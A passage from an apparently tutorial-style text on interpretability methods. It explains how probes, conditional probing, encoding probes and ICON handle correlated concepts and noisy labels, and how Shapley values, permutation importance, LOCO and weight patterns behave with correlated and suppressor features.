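The checks so far vary one named proxy at a time. If an analyst has labels for twenty proxies, and most of them can't be edited cleanly, the analyst can instead include them all in one analysis. In the running example, adding length to the regression of grades on argument removed the false coefficient of 0.8. Several methods make the same adjustment for a whole layer of activations. They work well when the labels are accurate, but they differ in how they treat variance that two concepts share.

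### Surface baselines

The simplest control is to predict the target label without the model's activations. If word count predicts argument quality with an R² of 0.64 and the probe also reaches 0.64, the probe's score is no evidence that the layer holds any information about argument quality beyond length.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, used such a baseline to study benchmark contamination, in which a model has seen a test's questions during training. One way to look for contamination is to train a probe to distinguish texts the model saw in training from texts it did not. In WikiMIA, a popular dataset for this purpose, the seen texts are older than the unseen ones, so the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. Braun's baseline classifier used character sequences, word counts, averaged word embeddings and likelihood scores from a different language model. It classified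 86% of the WikiMIA texts correctly without using the tested model's activations. A probe that scores 86% on WikiMIA may therefore have detected only the difference in age.

Braun also compared training and held-out texts from the Pile, a large public collection. Both sets come from the same sources, and the baseline got between 49% and 52% right, no better than guessing. If a probe could separate these two sets, that would be much better evidence of memorisation.

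Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's gives an inflated difference when the baseline is badly fitted, because some of the surface difference remains in the result. In simulations without any memorisation, Braun tested the largest such difference in accuracy across the layers. The false positive rate rose from 3% to 99% as the number of features in the baseline went from 96 to 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to estimate from the same number of texts, so its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%.

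Braun's alternative measures how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer, so any constant baseline cancels out. It then subtracts the same pattern for two groups of unseen texts that differ on the surface about as much as the original groups do. Braun applied this to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. One of four tests gave a p-value of 0.0075. But the correction depended on how the unseen texts were split, and across eight random splits it varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation the test allowed for. Including that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. A test that ignores the error in its estimate of a proxy's effect understates the uncertainty in its result.

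### Conditional probing

Subtracting the baseline's R² from the probe's can mislead even when the baseline is well fitted. Suppose a layer holds only the part of argument quality (T) that length (P) does not predict, U = T − 0.8P. A probe on this layer reaches an R² of 0.36, and length alone reaches 0.64. The difference of −0.28 looks like a failure, although the layer holds exactly the information about quality that length lacks.

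Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a simple remedy, which is to give the baseline to both probes.

1. Train a probe to predict argument from length alone.
2. Train another to predict argument from length and the layer's activations together.
3. Score both on new essays and subtract the first score from the second.

The table compares the two differences for three possible layers.

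| What the layer holds | R², layer alone | R², length alone | Layer minus length | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| The part of argument that length does not predict | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| Length and argument | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Hewitt and colleagues had a case like the second row in mind. Most English words have nearly always the same part of speech wherever they appear, so predicting it from the word alone is a strong baseline. A layer that encoded only the exceptions would score below that baseline, even though it would contain the information the model had computed from context.

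They measured the gain as the number of bits by which a probe of a chosen type can reduce uncertainty about the label. Restricting the type of probe matters because, if any computation were allowed, a list that gave every sentence its own number would hold as much information as a language model's activations. A probe could look up each sentence by its number and analyse it from scratch.

In ELMo, an early language model, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the two layers was therefore information the word itself already supplied. RoBERTa, a larger model with twelve layers above the embeddings, showed the same pattern for parts of speech. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the word did not change the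 trend across layers.

The method controls only for what is in the baseline, so the analyst may need to add other labelled proxies, such as spelling.

### The encoding probe

Shen and colleagues predict the activations from the concepts. They fit a ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks large coefficients, to predict each activation from all the labelled concepts. They then remove one concept, refit the regression and compare the errors on new data:

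contribution of a concept = unexplained variance without it − unexplained variance with all concepts

For a layer that holds only length, removing argument leaves the unexplained variance at 0. Removing length raises it to 0.36, since argument still predicts the other 0.64, and removing both raises it to 1. Length's measured contribution is therefore only 0.36, even though the layer holds nothing else. Removing the concepts together as well as separately shows how much variance they share.

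With accurate labels and linear relationships, conditional probing and the encoding probe agree on whether a concept's contribution is zero, because both depend on whether argument and the activations are still correlated after length is removed from each. But the sizes of their estimates can differ greatly. Suppose one activation out of 768 equals U exactly, the others are unrelated to argument or length, and all have the same variance. The conditional gain is 0.36, the highest possible, because a probe needs only the one activation that equals U. The contribution measured by the encoding probe is 1/768, or 0.13% of the layer's variance.

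This difference appeared in Shen and colleagues' experiments on wav2vec2, a speech model. Ordinary probes on its best layers identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, averaged over the classes. The two tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of classes, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that the model represents speakers more strongly than sounds. In the encoding probe, removing the speech-sound labels increased the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did.

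They then tested versions of the model with further training. In a version trained to identify speakers, removing the speaker labels left almost all the variance of the top layers unexplained, while removing the speech sounds barely mattered, even though a probe could still decode the sounds from those layers better than chance. In another version, trained to transcribe speech, a probe could still identify speakers, but speaker identity contributed very little.

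A second experiment examined syntax, which includes a word's part of speech and its place in the sentence structure. Researchers had suspected that probes for syntax mostly detect the identity of the word. Shen and colleagues represented each word by a standard vector of 100 numbers that is the same in every sentence. In BERT, a text model, and in two versions of wav2vec2, removing the syntactic labels from the regression while keeping the word vectors increased the unexplained variance. Removing the word vectors increased it more.

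The result is evidence that syntax makes its own contribution. However, the word vectors don't fully capture word identity. A linear classifier could identify the part of speech from them only 63% of the time, although the word itself is usually enough to determine it. Some of the effect attributed to the syntactic labels may therefore come from information about word identity that the vectors missed.

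The comparison between words and syntax is also less secure because a concept described in more detail explains more. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors' contribution fell to 57% of its original size, and at 10 numbers it fell to 29%. Comparing the same set of labels across models is therefore safer than comparing different sets within one model.

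### Dividing the shared variance is a convention

Removing one concept at a time attributes the variance that correlated concepts share to none of them. An analyst who wants the concepts' percentages to add up to 100% needs a rule for dividing that variance, and the data cannot determine which rule to use.

Suppose the essay grader rewards argument and length equally, so that Y = T + P, and the two have the usual correlation of 0.8. The variance of the output is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, and its covariance with either variable is 1.8. Either variable alone therefore explains 1.8²/3.6 = 0.90 of the variance, and adding the other explains the remaining 0.10. The analyst can report argument's share as 0.90 by counting it first, or as 0.10 by counting it second.

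| Measure | Argument's figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | 0.90 | How well does argument alone predict the grade? |
| Unique contribution | 0.10 | How much accuracy is lost without argument if length stays? |
| Partial R² | 1.00 | How much of what length leaves unexplained does argument explain? |
| Shapley average | 0.50 | What does argument add on average, over both orders of entry? |
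| Order of entry | 0.90 or 0.10 | What does argument add to the variables entered before it? |

All these numbers correctly describe a grader whose formula is completely known. They differ because each measure has a different way of treating the 0.80 of the variance that either variable could account for. If the essays were chosen so that argument and length were uncorrelated, there would be no shared variance, and every measure except partial R² would give 0.50.

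The relevant number for a claim that the grader uses argument is the coefficient in the long regression, which is 1 for both variables. It measures how much the grade changes when one variable changes alone. Shares of variance also depend on the correlations in the auditing dataset, so the shares for the same grader differ between sets of essays.

The rules also differ in how they treat a concept that the model ignores. If the grade equals length alone, argument's marginal R² is 0.64, its unique contribution is 0 and its Shapley average is 0.32. The Shapley average splits the shared part equally, so it gives argument nearly a third of the credit for a grade on which it has no effect. Entering the stronger variable first correctly gives all the credit to length.

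### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues wanted to reduce false alarms when screening a network for shortcuts, so they chose the rule that favours the stronger variable. Their method, ICON, applies this rule to a whole layer.

1. Standardise every activation and every concept. Add the outcome, the label that the network learned to predict, to the list of concepts.
2. Find one weighted sum of the concepts and one weighted sum of the activations that have the largest possible covariance with each other. This technique is called partial least squares.
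3. Subtract from the activations what their weighted sum predicts, do the same for the concepts, and look for the next pair of sums. Stop when a new pair accounts for less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Within each pair, rank the concepts by their squared weights. Enter them in that order into a regression that predicts the sum of activations, and credit each concept with the variance it adds.
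5. Convert the credits into shares of the layer's variance and add them up over the pairs. Report the rest as unexplained.

When the layer is a single output, there is only one pair, and each concept's weight is proportional to its correlation with the output. ICON then enters the concepts in order of that correlation. For a grade of P + 0.9T, ICON assigns 0.91 of the variance to length and 0.09 to argument, although argument's effect is nine tenths as large as length's. A low ICON share for a concept that overlaps with a stronger one is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

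#### A simulation with a known answer

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on artificial images that resemble simple brain scans. They had written the program that generated the images, so they could calculate how much of each layer's variance each concept caused. Of 100 concepts, only 15 affected the images. Many of the others were correlated with one of those 15, with correlations of up to 0.6. The researchers trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

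The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is complete disagreement. The alternatives included linear probes, concept directions and the standard measures of shared variance.

| Layer | ICON's error | Smallest error among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique contribution) |
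| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique contribution) |

Rane and colleagues call the unique contribution "partial R²". It did slightly better than ICON at the output, where there is only one number to predict and ordinary regression works well. One layer earlier, it was the best alternative to ICON, but it needed about 5,000 images to match the accuracy ICON reached with a few hundred. It probably needed more images partly because any added variable improves the fit slightly by chance, and these small gains add up over many irrelevant concepts.

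The probes did worst on irrelevant concepts that were correlated with a real cause. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to these concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimate hardly changed.

However, the simulation suits ICON's rule. The concepts that affected the images were independent of one another, and the concepts that correlated with them had no effect. So in any pair of correlated concepts that didn't include the outcome, at most one affected the images. The labels were also free of error. The results show that the rule works under these conditions, but the simulation doesn't test it on two correlated concepts that both matter.

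#### Skin lesions

In the skin-cancer tests, linear probes had falsely flagged an artificial microscope lens in a classifier trained on images without one. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the total concept importance in that classifier's last two layers, even when the lens's correlation with melanoma reached 0.94. In a classifier that did use the lens, ICON also gave less than 1% to a timestamp that was absent from all the training images, although the timestamp's correlation with the lens reached 0.95.

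ICON's importance scores also rose when classifiers did rely on the lens. Rane and colleagues trained ten classifiers with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and as that share increased, the lens's relative importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. In a classifier trained without the lens, the early layers still encoded it because it was visible in the audit images, but later layers filtered it out. In a classifier trained with the lens in 40% of melanomas, it remained important through to the output. An analyst should therefore compare several layers.

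These tests checked for false alarms at correlations up to 0.95, but for missed shortcuts only at 0.30. When the lens and melanoma are strongly correlated, it is harder to tell which one the classifier uses, so ICON might attribute the effect of a real shortcut to the diagnosis. The percentages also exclude the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more in every hidden layer.

#### Two brain-imaging audits

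The researchers then audited two networks trained on UK Biobank brain scans, using 30 labelled concepts such as sex, income and scanner settings. The first network distinguished binge drinkers from non-drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed more of its output to sex than to any other concept, and binge drinking explained almost nothing more. A linear probe also ranked sex highly but gave weight to several health variables too, so its results did not show whether the network had detected any sign of drinking.

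To check, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on people chosen so that sex no longer correlated with binge drinking. Accuracy fell to 53.3%, a loss of two thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing. This strongly supports the explanation that the first network mostly recognised sex.

The second network predicted people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its predictions to age and under 1% to a few other concepts combined, leaving 22% unexplained. The probe, by contrast, gave employment status and sex the highest scores after age. Both correlate with age or with features of the brain, so their high scores are not surprising.

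Two further tests supported ICON. In the first, the researchers built test sets in which a concept no longer correlated with age. If the network had used that concept as a substitute for age, its predictions should have become less accurate. The average error changed by at most 0.07 years for the six concepts they could test this way. They could not build such a test set for employment status because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.

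The second test predicted both the network's output and the concept being tested from age and seven other concepts, then checked whether the two sets of residuals were correlated. This is the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell procedure with a flexible model in place of a linear one. The test found a dependence for scan date, reaction time and drinking frequency. These were ICON's top three concepts after age, though ICON gave each less than half a percent.

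Including the outcome among the concepts can be misleading. Suppose an essay grader adds up five surface features, each of which correlates at 0.6 with the teachers' grade, and the features have nothing else in common. The teachers' grade correlates more strongly with the sum than any single feature does, so ICON would enter the teachers' grade first and give it 74% of the variance. Each feature would get about 5%. The 74% would not be evidence that the grader is sound, because its score depends only on the surface features.

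This pattern is unlikely for the 30 measured concepts in the age network, since they added so little beyond age, but it remains possible for unlabelled features. Part of those features' effect would be in the unexplained 22%, and the rest would be counted under age.

### Noisy labels defeat the control

An analyst can count words almost perfectly, but measuring most proxies requires judgement. Suppose the grader rewards fluency (P) instead of length, and fluency correlates at 0.8 with argument. People have to rate fluency, and their ratings (M) equal P plus random error. The *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in fluency. If P has a variance of 1, a reliability of 0.8 means that the error has a variance of 0.25.

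The grade still equals P, so argument should get a coefficient of 0 once fluency is in the regression. With these ratings it gets

coefficient of T = 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.36) = 0.33

The 0.8 is the omitted-variable bias with no control. The fraction is the share of that bias that remains after controlling for the noisy fluency ratings. In the fraction, 0.25 is the variance of the rating error and 0.36 is the variance in fluency that argument does not predict. Argument still predicts the grade because, among essays with the same fluency rating, the better-argued ones tend to have higher true fluency. As with the mismeasured length earlier, the remaining share grows as the correlation rises. At a correlation of 0.95, the same ratings would leave 72% of the bias in place.

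Every method in this section has this problem. If a layer holds only fluency, the noisy ratings alone predict argument with an R² of 0.51, and adding the layer raises this to 0.64. Conditional probing therefore gives a gain of 0.13, and the encoding probe gives a contribution of 0.05 for argument, although both should be 0.

ICON's rule hides the problem at first and then fails abruptly. The table shows the result for a single output that equals P.

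| Reliability of the fluency ratings | Coefficient on argument | ICON share, fluency ratings | ICON share, argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Argument explains 0.64 of the variance in the grade. When the ratings' reliability drops below 0.64, they explain less than argument does, so the rule enters argument first and attributes most of the output to the wrong concept. The usual advice is therefore reversed for such data, because a method that favours the strongest variable tends to favour the best-measured one.

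In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (2016), the psychologists Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni showed that controlling for an imprecise measure of a confounder can leave some of the confounding in place. Their example was the correlation between ice-cream sales and drownings, both of which rise in hot weather. The correlation disappears after controlling for the temperature, but not after controlling for people's rough ratings of the heat. In their simulations, tests of whether one concept matters beyond another had very high false positive rates, sometimes close to 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures.

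In the essay example, a larger sample makes a false positive more likely. If random noise with a variance of 1 is added to the grade, a test at the 5% level will give a false positive for argument in more than half of samples of 100 essays. With 1,000 essays, this will happen almost every time, because the estimate settles on 0.33 instead of 0.

Unlike adding more essays, collecting more ratings per essay reduces the bias. Averaging four independent ratings cuts the error variance to a quarter and the false coefficient to 0.12. The analyst can also use independent ratings to correct for measurement error. Because two raters' errors are unrelated, the covariance between their scores estimates the variance of true fluency, which can replace the variance of the ratings in the regression. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which apply the same idea to several variables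 at once.

The correction needs a good estimate of the reliability. If the true reliability is 0.8 and the analyst assumes 0.9, argument gets a coefficient of 0.21. If the analyst assumes 0.7, the coefficient is −0.43, which is a larger error than making no correction.

### Whether a poor control is better than none

Economists have long had to decide whether to include a rough measurement of a variable they cannot observe, such as years of schooling as a measure of skill. They call this measurement a *proxy variable*. In the example, the fluency ratings are a proxy variable for fluency, while fluency itself is the proxy that could be mistaken for argument.

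In 1972, Michael Wickens and Bennett McCallum independently showed that including even a poor measurement of a variable leaves less bias than omitting the variable, if the measurement errors are random. This follows from the formula above, in which the fraction of the bias that remains is the error variance divided by the sum of the error variance and a positive number. That fraction is always less than 1, so even very noisy ratings remove some of the bias, though only a little.

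Peter Frost showed in 1979 that this can fail if the errors are not random. Suppose good arguments lead raters to overrate fluency, so that M = P + T + random error, with the same error variance of 0.25. Argument's coefficient becomes −0.26, and the grader appears to penalise good arguments. If a strong argument instead makes clumsy sentences stand out, so that M = P − T + random error, the coefficient is 0.92, which is worse than the 0.80 without any control.

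Errors of this kind are especially likely when the same annotator or language model labels both the target and the proxy. An annotator who overrates an essay on one scale may well overrate it on the other. Using different annotators for the two concepts, or giving each annotator only the information needed to label one concept, makes the errors closer to random.

### Controls that absorb the target

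Conversely, a control can remove part of what the analyst wants to measure. Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2025), in *The Correlated Proxy Problem*, give an example from American schools, where Black pupils are more likely than White pupils to receive special education. The question is whether the schools' selection process contributes to this gap or only reflects a difference in disability rates.

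Nobody can observe disability directly, so researchers often compare pupils with equal test scores. In a national sample of 6,486 fifth-graders, Black pupils were 3 percentage points more likely to receive special education, although the difference was not statistically significant. With test scores held equal, they were 9 points less likely to receive it. Researchers have taken results like this as evidence that schools overlook disabilities in Black pupils.

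But test scores also reflect unequal schooling, and under federal law a pupil whose low scores result from a lack of educational opportunity does not have a learning disability. If schools place such pupils in special education anyway, that is part of the selection process's contribution, and controlling for test scores removes it. With γ for the racial gap in test scores among pupils with the same level of disability, and b for the effect of a one-point change in scores on placement, the amount removed by mistake is

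γ × b

Scores are in standard deviations, b is −0.28, and the full gap in scores is −0.47. If disability accounts for none of that gap, γ is −0.47, the mistake is 0.13, and the corrected difference is +0.04 instead of −0.09. If disability accounts for a quarter of the gap, the corrected difference is about +0.01. Souto-Maior and colleagues calculate that even a quarter would imply implausibly large differences in disability. The sign of the result therefore depends on γ, which is not in the data.

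The same thing can happen with the essay grader. Suppose the teachers' rubric defines good argument as the sum of two unrelated and equally variable parts, the use of evidence and logical structure, and the grader rewards only evidence. Argument alone then explains half the variance in grades. If the analyst controls for the number of citations, which closely tracks the use of evidence, argument's coefficient falls close to 0. The grader still rewards part of good argument, but the regression attributes that effect to citations.

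Noise in the target's labels makes the target look less important than it is, whereas noise in a proxy's labels makes the target look more important. Suppose the grade equals argument, the argument labels have a reliability of 0.8, and the analyst measures fluency without error. Argument then gets a coefficient of 0.59 instead of 1, and fluency gets 0.33 instead of 0. An analyst should therefore report the reliability of both sets of labels.

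Rane and colleagues advise giving ICON every available labelled concept. This is reasonable when a concept is clearly distinct from the target, as a lens artefact is from a melanoma. When a concept overlaps with the target by definition, as citations do with good argument, the analyst should run the analysis with and without it. If the target's effect disappears only when citations are included, the next step is to replace the broad "good argument" label with separate labels for evidence and logical structure, and test each.

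## Reading feature attributions when features are correlated

The methods in the last section need a label for every concept and a new regression. Attribution methods start from a trained model and compare what it does with and without a feature. Which of the several ways to remove a feature is used usually matters little when features are uncorrelated, but when they are correlated, it can determine whether a feature that the model ignores gets any credit.

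### Shapley values

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Let the members join one at a time, credit each with the resulting rise in winnings, and average over every possible order of joining. For a prediction, the features take the place of the members. Revealing them one at a time moves the expected output from the average over all cases to the model's output for this case. With v(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known,

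Shapley value of feature j = average over all orders of v(S and j) − v(S)

where S contains the features that come before j. The values of all the features add up to the difference between this output and the average one.

The formula doesn't specify how to fill in the features that are still unknown. The *marginal* version draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values, while the *conditional* version draws them only from cases that share those values.

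Suppose a grader receives two numbers for each essay, x₁ for length and x₂ for argument quality. Both are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. The grader returns 2·x₁ and ignores x₂. The two versions give different results for an essay with x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0 | 0 |
| Only length known | 2 | 2 |
| Only argument known | 0 | 1.6 |
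| Both known | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of length | 2 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value of argument | 0 | 0.8 |

Essays with an argument score of 1 have an average length of 0.8, so their expected output is 1.6. In the conditional version, argument therefore adds 1.6 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages to 0.8. Argument's regression coefficient is also 1.6 without length and 0 with it, so in this case the conditional value contains half of the omitted-variable bias.

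### Which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They reason that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relationships in the world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them and let the others vary as they naturally do, regardless of the values set, which is what the marginal version does. In their example, two binary features are always equal and the model returns the first. The conditional version gives half of the credit to the second feature, which the model ignores.

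Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi had already objected to such results. They proposed an axiom called Dummy, under which a feature must get a value of 0 if changing it never changes the output. They also criticised both versions for lacking symmetry. If a model adds two features and both equal 2, the one with the lower average gets more credit. Janzing and colleagues accept this result because a value farther from its average moves the sum farther from the sum's average.

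The main objection to the marginal version is that it evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. For example, if the features are an essay's word count and its number of different words, it may combine 100 words with 300 different ones. The training data contains no such essay, so a network's output for it may be arbitrary. Two networks that give the same output for every possible essay can therefore get different marginal values, although their conditional values are always the same. Kjersti Aas and colleagues developed better ways to estimate the conditional distributions, but Janzing and colleagues consider this improvement mistaken.

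Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four features of 25,535 people. Body mass index was not one of the four, but the conditional version still gave it credit because it correlates with features the model uses. Chen and colleagues note that this could help reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature, although a table of correlations could do that too.

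They then compared the two versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and they replaced the features that each version ranked as most important for an applicant with those features' averages. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the other one. This result was almost guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the predicted log odds change when the average replaces it.

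The second task used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of these genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso to predict it. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. When several genes are correlated, the lasso may keep the wrong one, and the conditional ranking gives some of that gene's credit to the others. The marginal ranking found more of the genes when the lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated variables.

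In the gene task, the model is only a tool for finding out what determines the drug response. Claiming that a model uses a concept requires the marginal value, and a check that the result does not come from impossible inputs. A positive conditional value for argument shows only that better-argued essays tend to get higher grades.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds the causal relations among the features to the calculation. If a third factor, such as the pupil's age, causes both length and argument quality, setting one does not change the other, and the causal values equal the marginal values, 2 for length and 0 for argument. If better arguments cause longer essays, setting argument to 1 raises the expected length to 0.8, and the values become 1.2 for length and 0.8 for argument. These values are useful to a pupil who wants to know the total effect of arguing better, including the part that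 runs through length.

### Permutation importance and leaving a feature out

Shapley values usually explain one output at a time. To measure a feature's importance for accuracy over a whole dataset, analysts often shuffle its values among the cases and record how much the model's error rises. This is called *permutation importance*. In *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO, the analyst trains a new model without the feature and compares its error with the original model's.

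The next table shows the results of both methods for a grader whose output equals length, when the outcome it predicts is also length. Each figure is the increase in squared error divided by the outcome's variance.

| Correlation of length and argument | Shuffling length | Removing length and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

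Shuffling gives each essay the length of another, and the difference between two independent lengths has a variance of 2. LOCO instead retrains the grader without length, so the new grader can use argument in its place. At a correlation of 0.99, the new grader does almost as well, so LOCO gives a tiny importance to the only feature that the original grader used. In a linear model with two correlated variables, a variable's LOCO importance is proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation (*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, 2025).

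A small LOCO value therefore means that the other features can replace this one. This helps someone decide which measurements to stop collecting, but it is not evidence about whether the existing model uses the feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise concludes that a change in importance due to correlation is a distortion only relative to a stated objective.

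Permutation importance keeps the original model but, like marginal Shapley values, relies on unrealistic inputs. Suppose argument and length correlate at 0.99 and a network has learned

grade = length + 0.5 × (argument − length)²

On real essays the last term averages 0.01, too small to notice. After the analyst shuffles the argument feature, the term averages 1, as much as a standard deviation of length. Argument then looks important because of how the network treats the artificial essays created by shuffling.

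Shuffling can also understate importance if the model spreads its weight over near-duplicate features. Suppose the grader averages the number of words and the number of characters, which are almost perfectly correlated. Shuffling either one raises the error by only 0.5, while shuffling both together raises it by 2. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) calls this masking and adjusts the scores of correlated variables upwards. In its example on wheat seeds, the adjustment significantly raised the scores of two correlated measurements and did not change the score of one that was nearly uncorrelated with the rest. In an audit, such an adjustment could also raise the score of a feature that matters little but correlates with an important one. Testing the correlated features as a group avoids this but gives a less specific answer. *Hierarchical Variable Importance with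 Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* groups features in a tree of clusters and tests smaller groups within the larger ones.

### Suppressor variables

A model can also rely on a feature that has no relation to the outcome. Suppose a grader has to predict argument quality from the number of reasons an essay gives (x₁) and its length (x₂). Longer essays give more reasons whatever their quality, and in this sample quality is unrelated to length. Then

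x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

where the signal is argument quality and the noise is length. As in the earlier probe that subtracted one activation from another to cancel noise, the best prediction is x₁ − x₂. Length gets a weight of −1, although length alone says nothing about quality. Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*, because it serves to suppress the noise in another variable.

An analyst who took the weights as facts about good essays would wrongly conclude that good essays are short. However, the weight of −1 correctly describes the grader, because padding an essay without adding reasons lowers its grade. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains why this matters in audits. If a model gives weight to a sensitive attribute, it may only be removing variance related to that attribute from other features, so the weight alone does not show whether the model penalises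 a group or corrects for a difference in measurement.

Suppression does not require high collinearity. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a study of phrases such as "pick up", discusses a change of sign in a regression where the VIF was only 1.10. For two standardised predictors, the coefficient of the one more weakly correlated with the outcome is

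(r_weak − r_strong × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r_weak and r_strong are the predictors' correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. A VIF of 1.10 corresponds to an r₁₂ of 0.3. If r_strong is 0.5 and r_weak is 0.1, the weaker predictor's coefficient is (0.1 − 0.15)/0.91, or −0.05. The VIF gives no warning of this.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a linear model's weights can mislead brain researchers. In one example, the two classes have different averages on the first channel but not on the second. The second channel's correlation with the class is only 0.04, yet the best classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

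Their remedy is to convert the weights into a *pattern*, which describes how strongly each feature varies with the model's output. For a model with one output,

pattern of a feature = cov(feature, output) / var(output)

For several outputs, the formula is A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹, where W contains the weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and Σₛ is that of the outputs. In the example with reasons and length, suppose the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1. The output is the signal, so its covariance is 1 with reasons and 0 with length. The formula therefore turns the weights of 1 and −1 into a pattern of 1 for reasons and 0 for length, the suppressor.

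The pattern is the slope from regressing each feature on the output by itself, so it has the same problem as the short regression. For the grader that returns length and ignores argument, the weights on length and argument are 1 and 0, but the pattern is 1 and 0.8. Converting weights to patterns removes credit from a suppressor that the model uses and gives credit to a correlated feature that it does not use. Both changes are errors in a claim about what a model uses, although they are improvements for Haufe and colleagues' question of where a signal is present in the brain.

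Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact results for a dozen methods. In their model, a class label of +1 or −1 affects only the first of two features, but the noise in the two is correlated, which makes the second a suppressor. They require an important feature to have some statistical association with the outcome, so the suppressor should get 0. Gradients, permutation importance, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case) and both versions of Shapley values for a prediction all gave it a nonzero value. Patterns gave it 0, as did methods based on the average output for each value of a single feature.

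The table shows both problems. The argument feature is unused in the grader that returns length, and the length feature is the suppressor in the grader that returns x₁ − x₂.

| Method | Credit to the unused feature | Credit to the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or gradient | No | Yes |
| Marginal Shapley value | No | Yes |
| Permutation importance | No | Yes |
| LOCO | No | Yes |
| Conditional Shapley value | Yes | Yes |
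| Pattern | Yes | No |

A benchmark can make either set of methods look wrong, depending on how it defines importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) used the same definition as Wilming and colleagues and found that many popular methods did poorly. This is good evidence against using these methods to discover which features are related to an outcome, but weaker evidence against using them to learn how a model computes its output.

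### Patterns for nonlinear models

A network has no single set of weights to convert, so *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) applies the conversion separately around each input.

1. Fit a linear model that imitates the network near the case, for instance with LIME.
2. Take real training cases and give more weight to those close to the case.
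3. Regress each feature on the linear model's output over these weighted cases.

They use the linear model's output in the last step because the true label would explain the task and not the network.

The attribution method PatternLocal was tested on small images in which the class depends on two shapes made of blocks. Half of the settings used smoothed background noise. As *EXACT* (2024), a benchmarking platform, explains, smoothing makes background pixels correlate with pixels inside the shapes, so a network can use the background to remove noise from the shapes. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods when the class depended on the combination of the two shapes, and when the shapes could move and rotate. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, it did no better than simple edge detectors, which don't use the network at all. The shapes' sharp edges made that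 setting easy for the edge detectors, which failed on example brain scans with less distinct artificial lesions.

PatternLocal needs enough training cases near the one it explains, and features that mean the same thing in every case. Pixels in aligned brain scans meet the second requirement better than pixels in ordinary photographs. PatternLocal's last step is a regression on one variable, so it can also assign importance to features that correlate with a proxy, as the linear pattern does.

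Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that looking at features one at a time misses combinations. In the earlier chatbot example, neither participant's answer alone predicts whether they agree, but the two together determine it. Martin and Haufe instead change how Shapley values treat the known features. Their example is a blood-sugar test for diabetes taken after breakfast, where

blood sugar = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 if diabetic + noise

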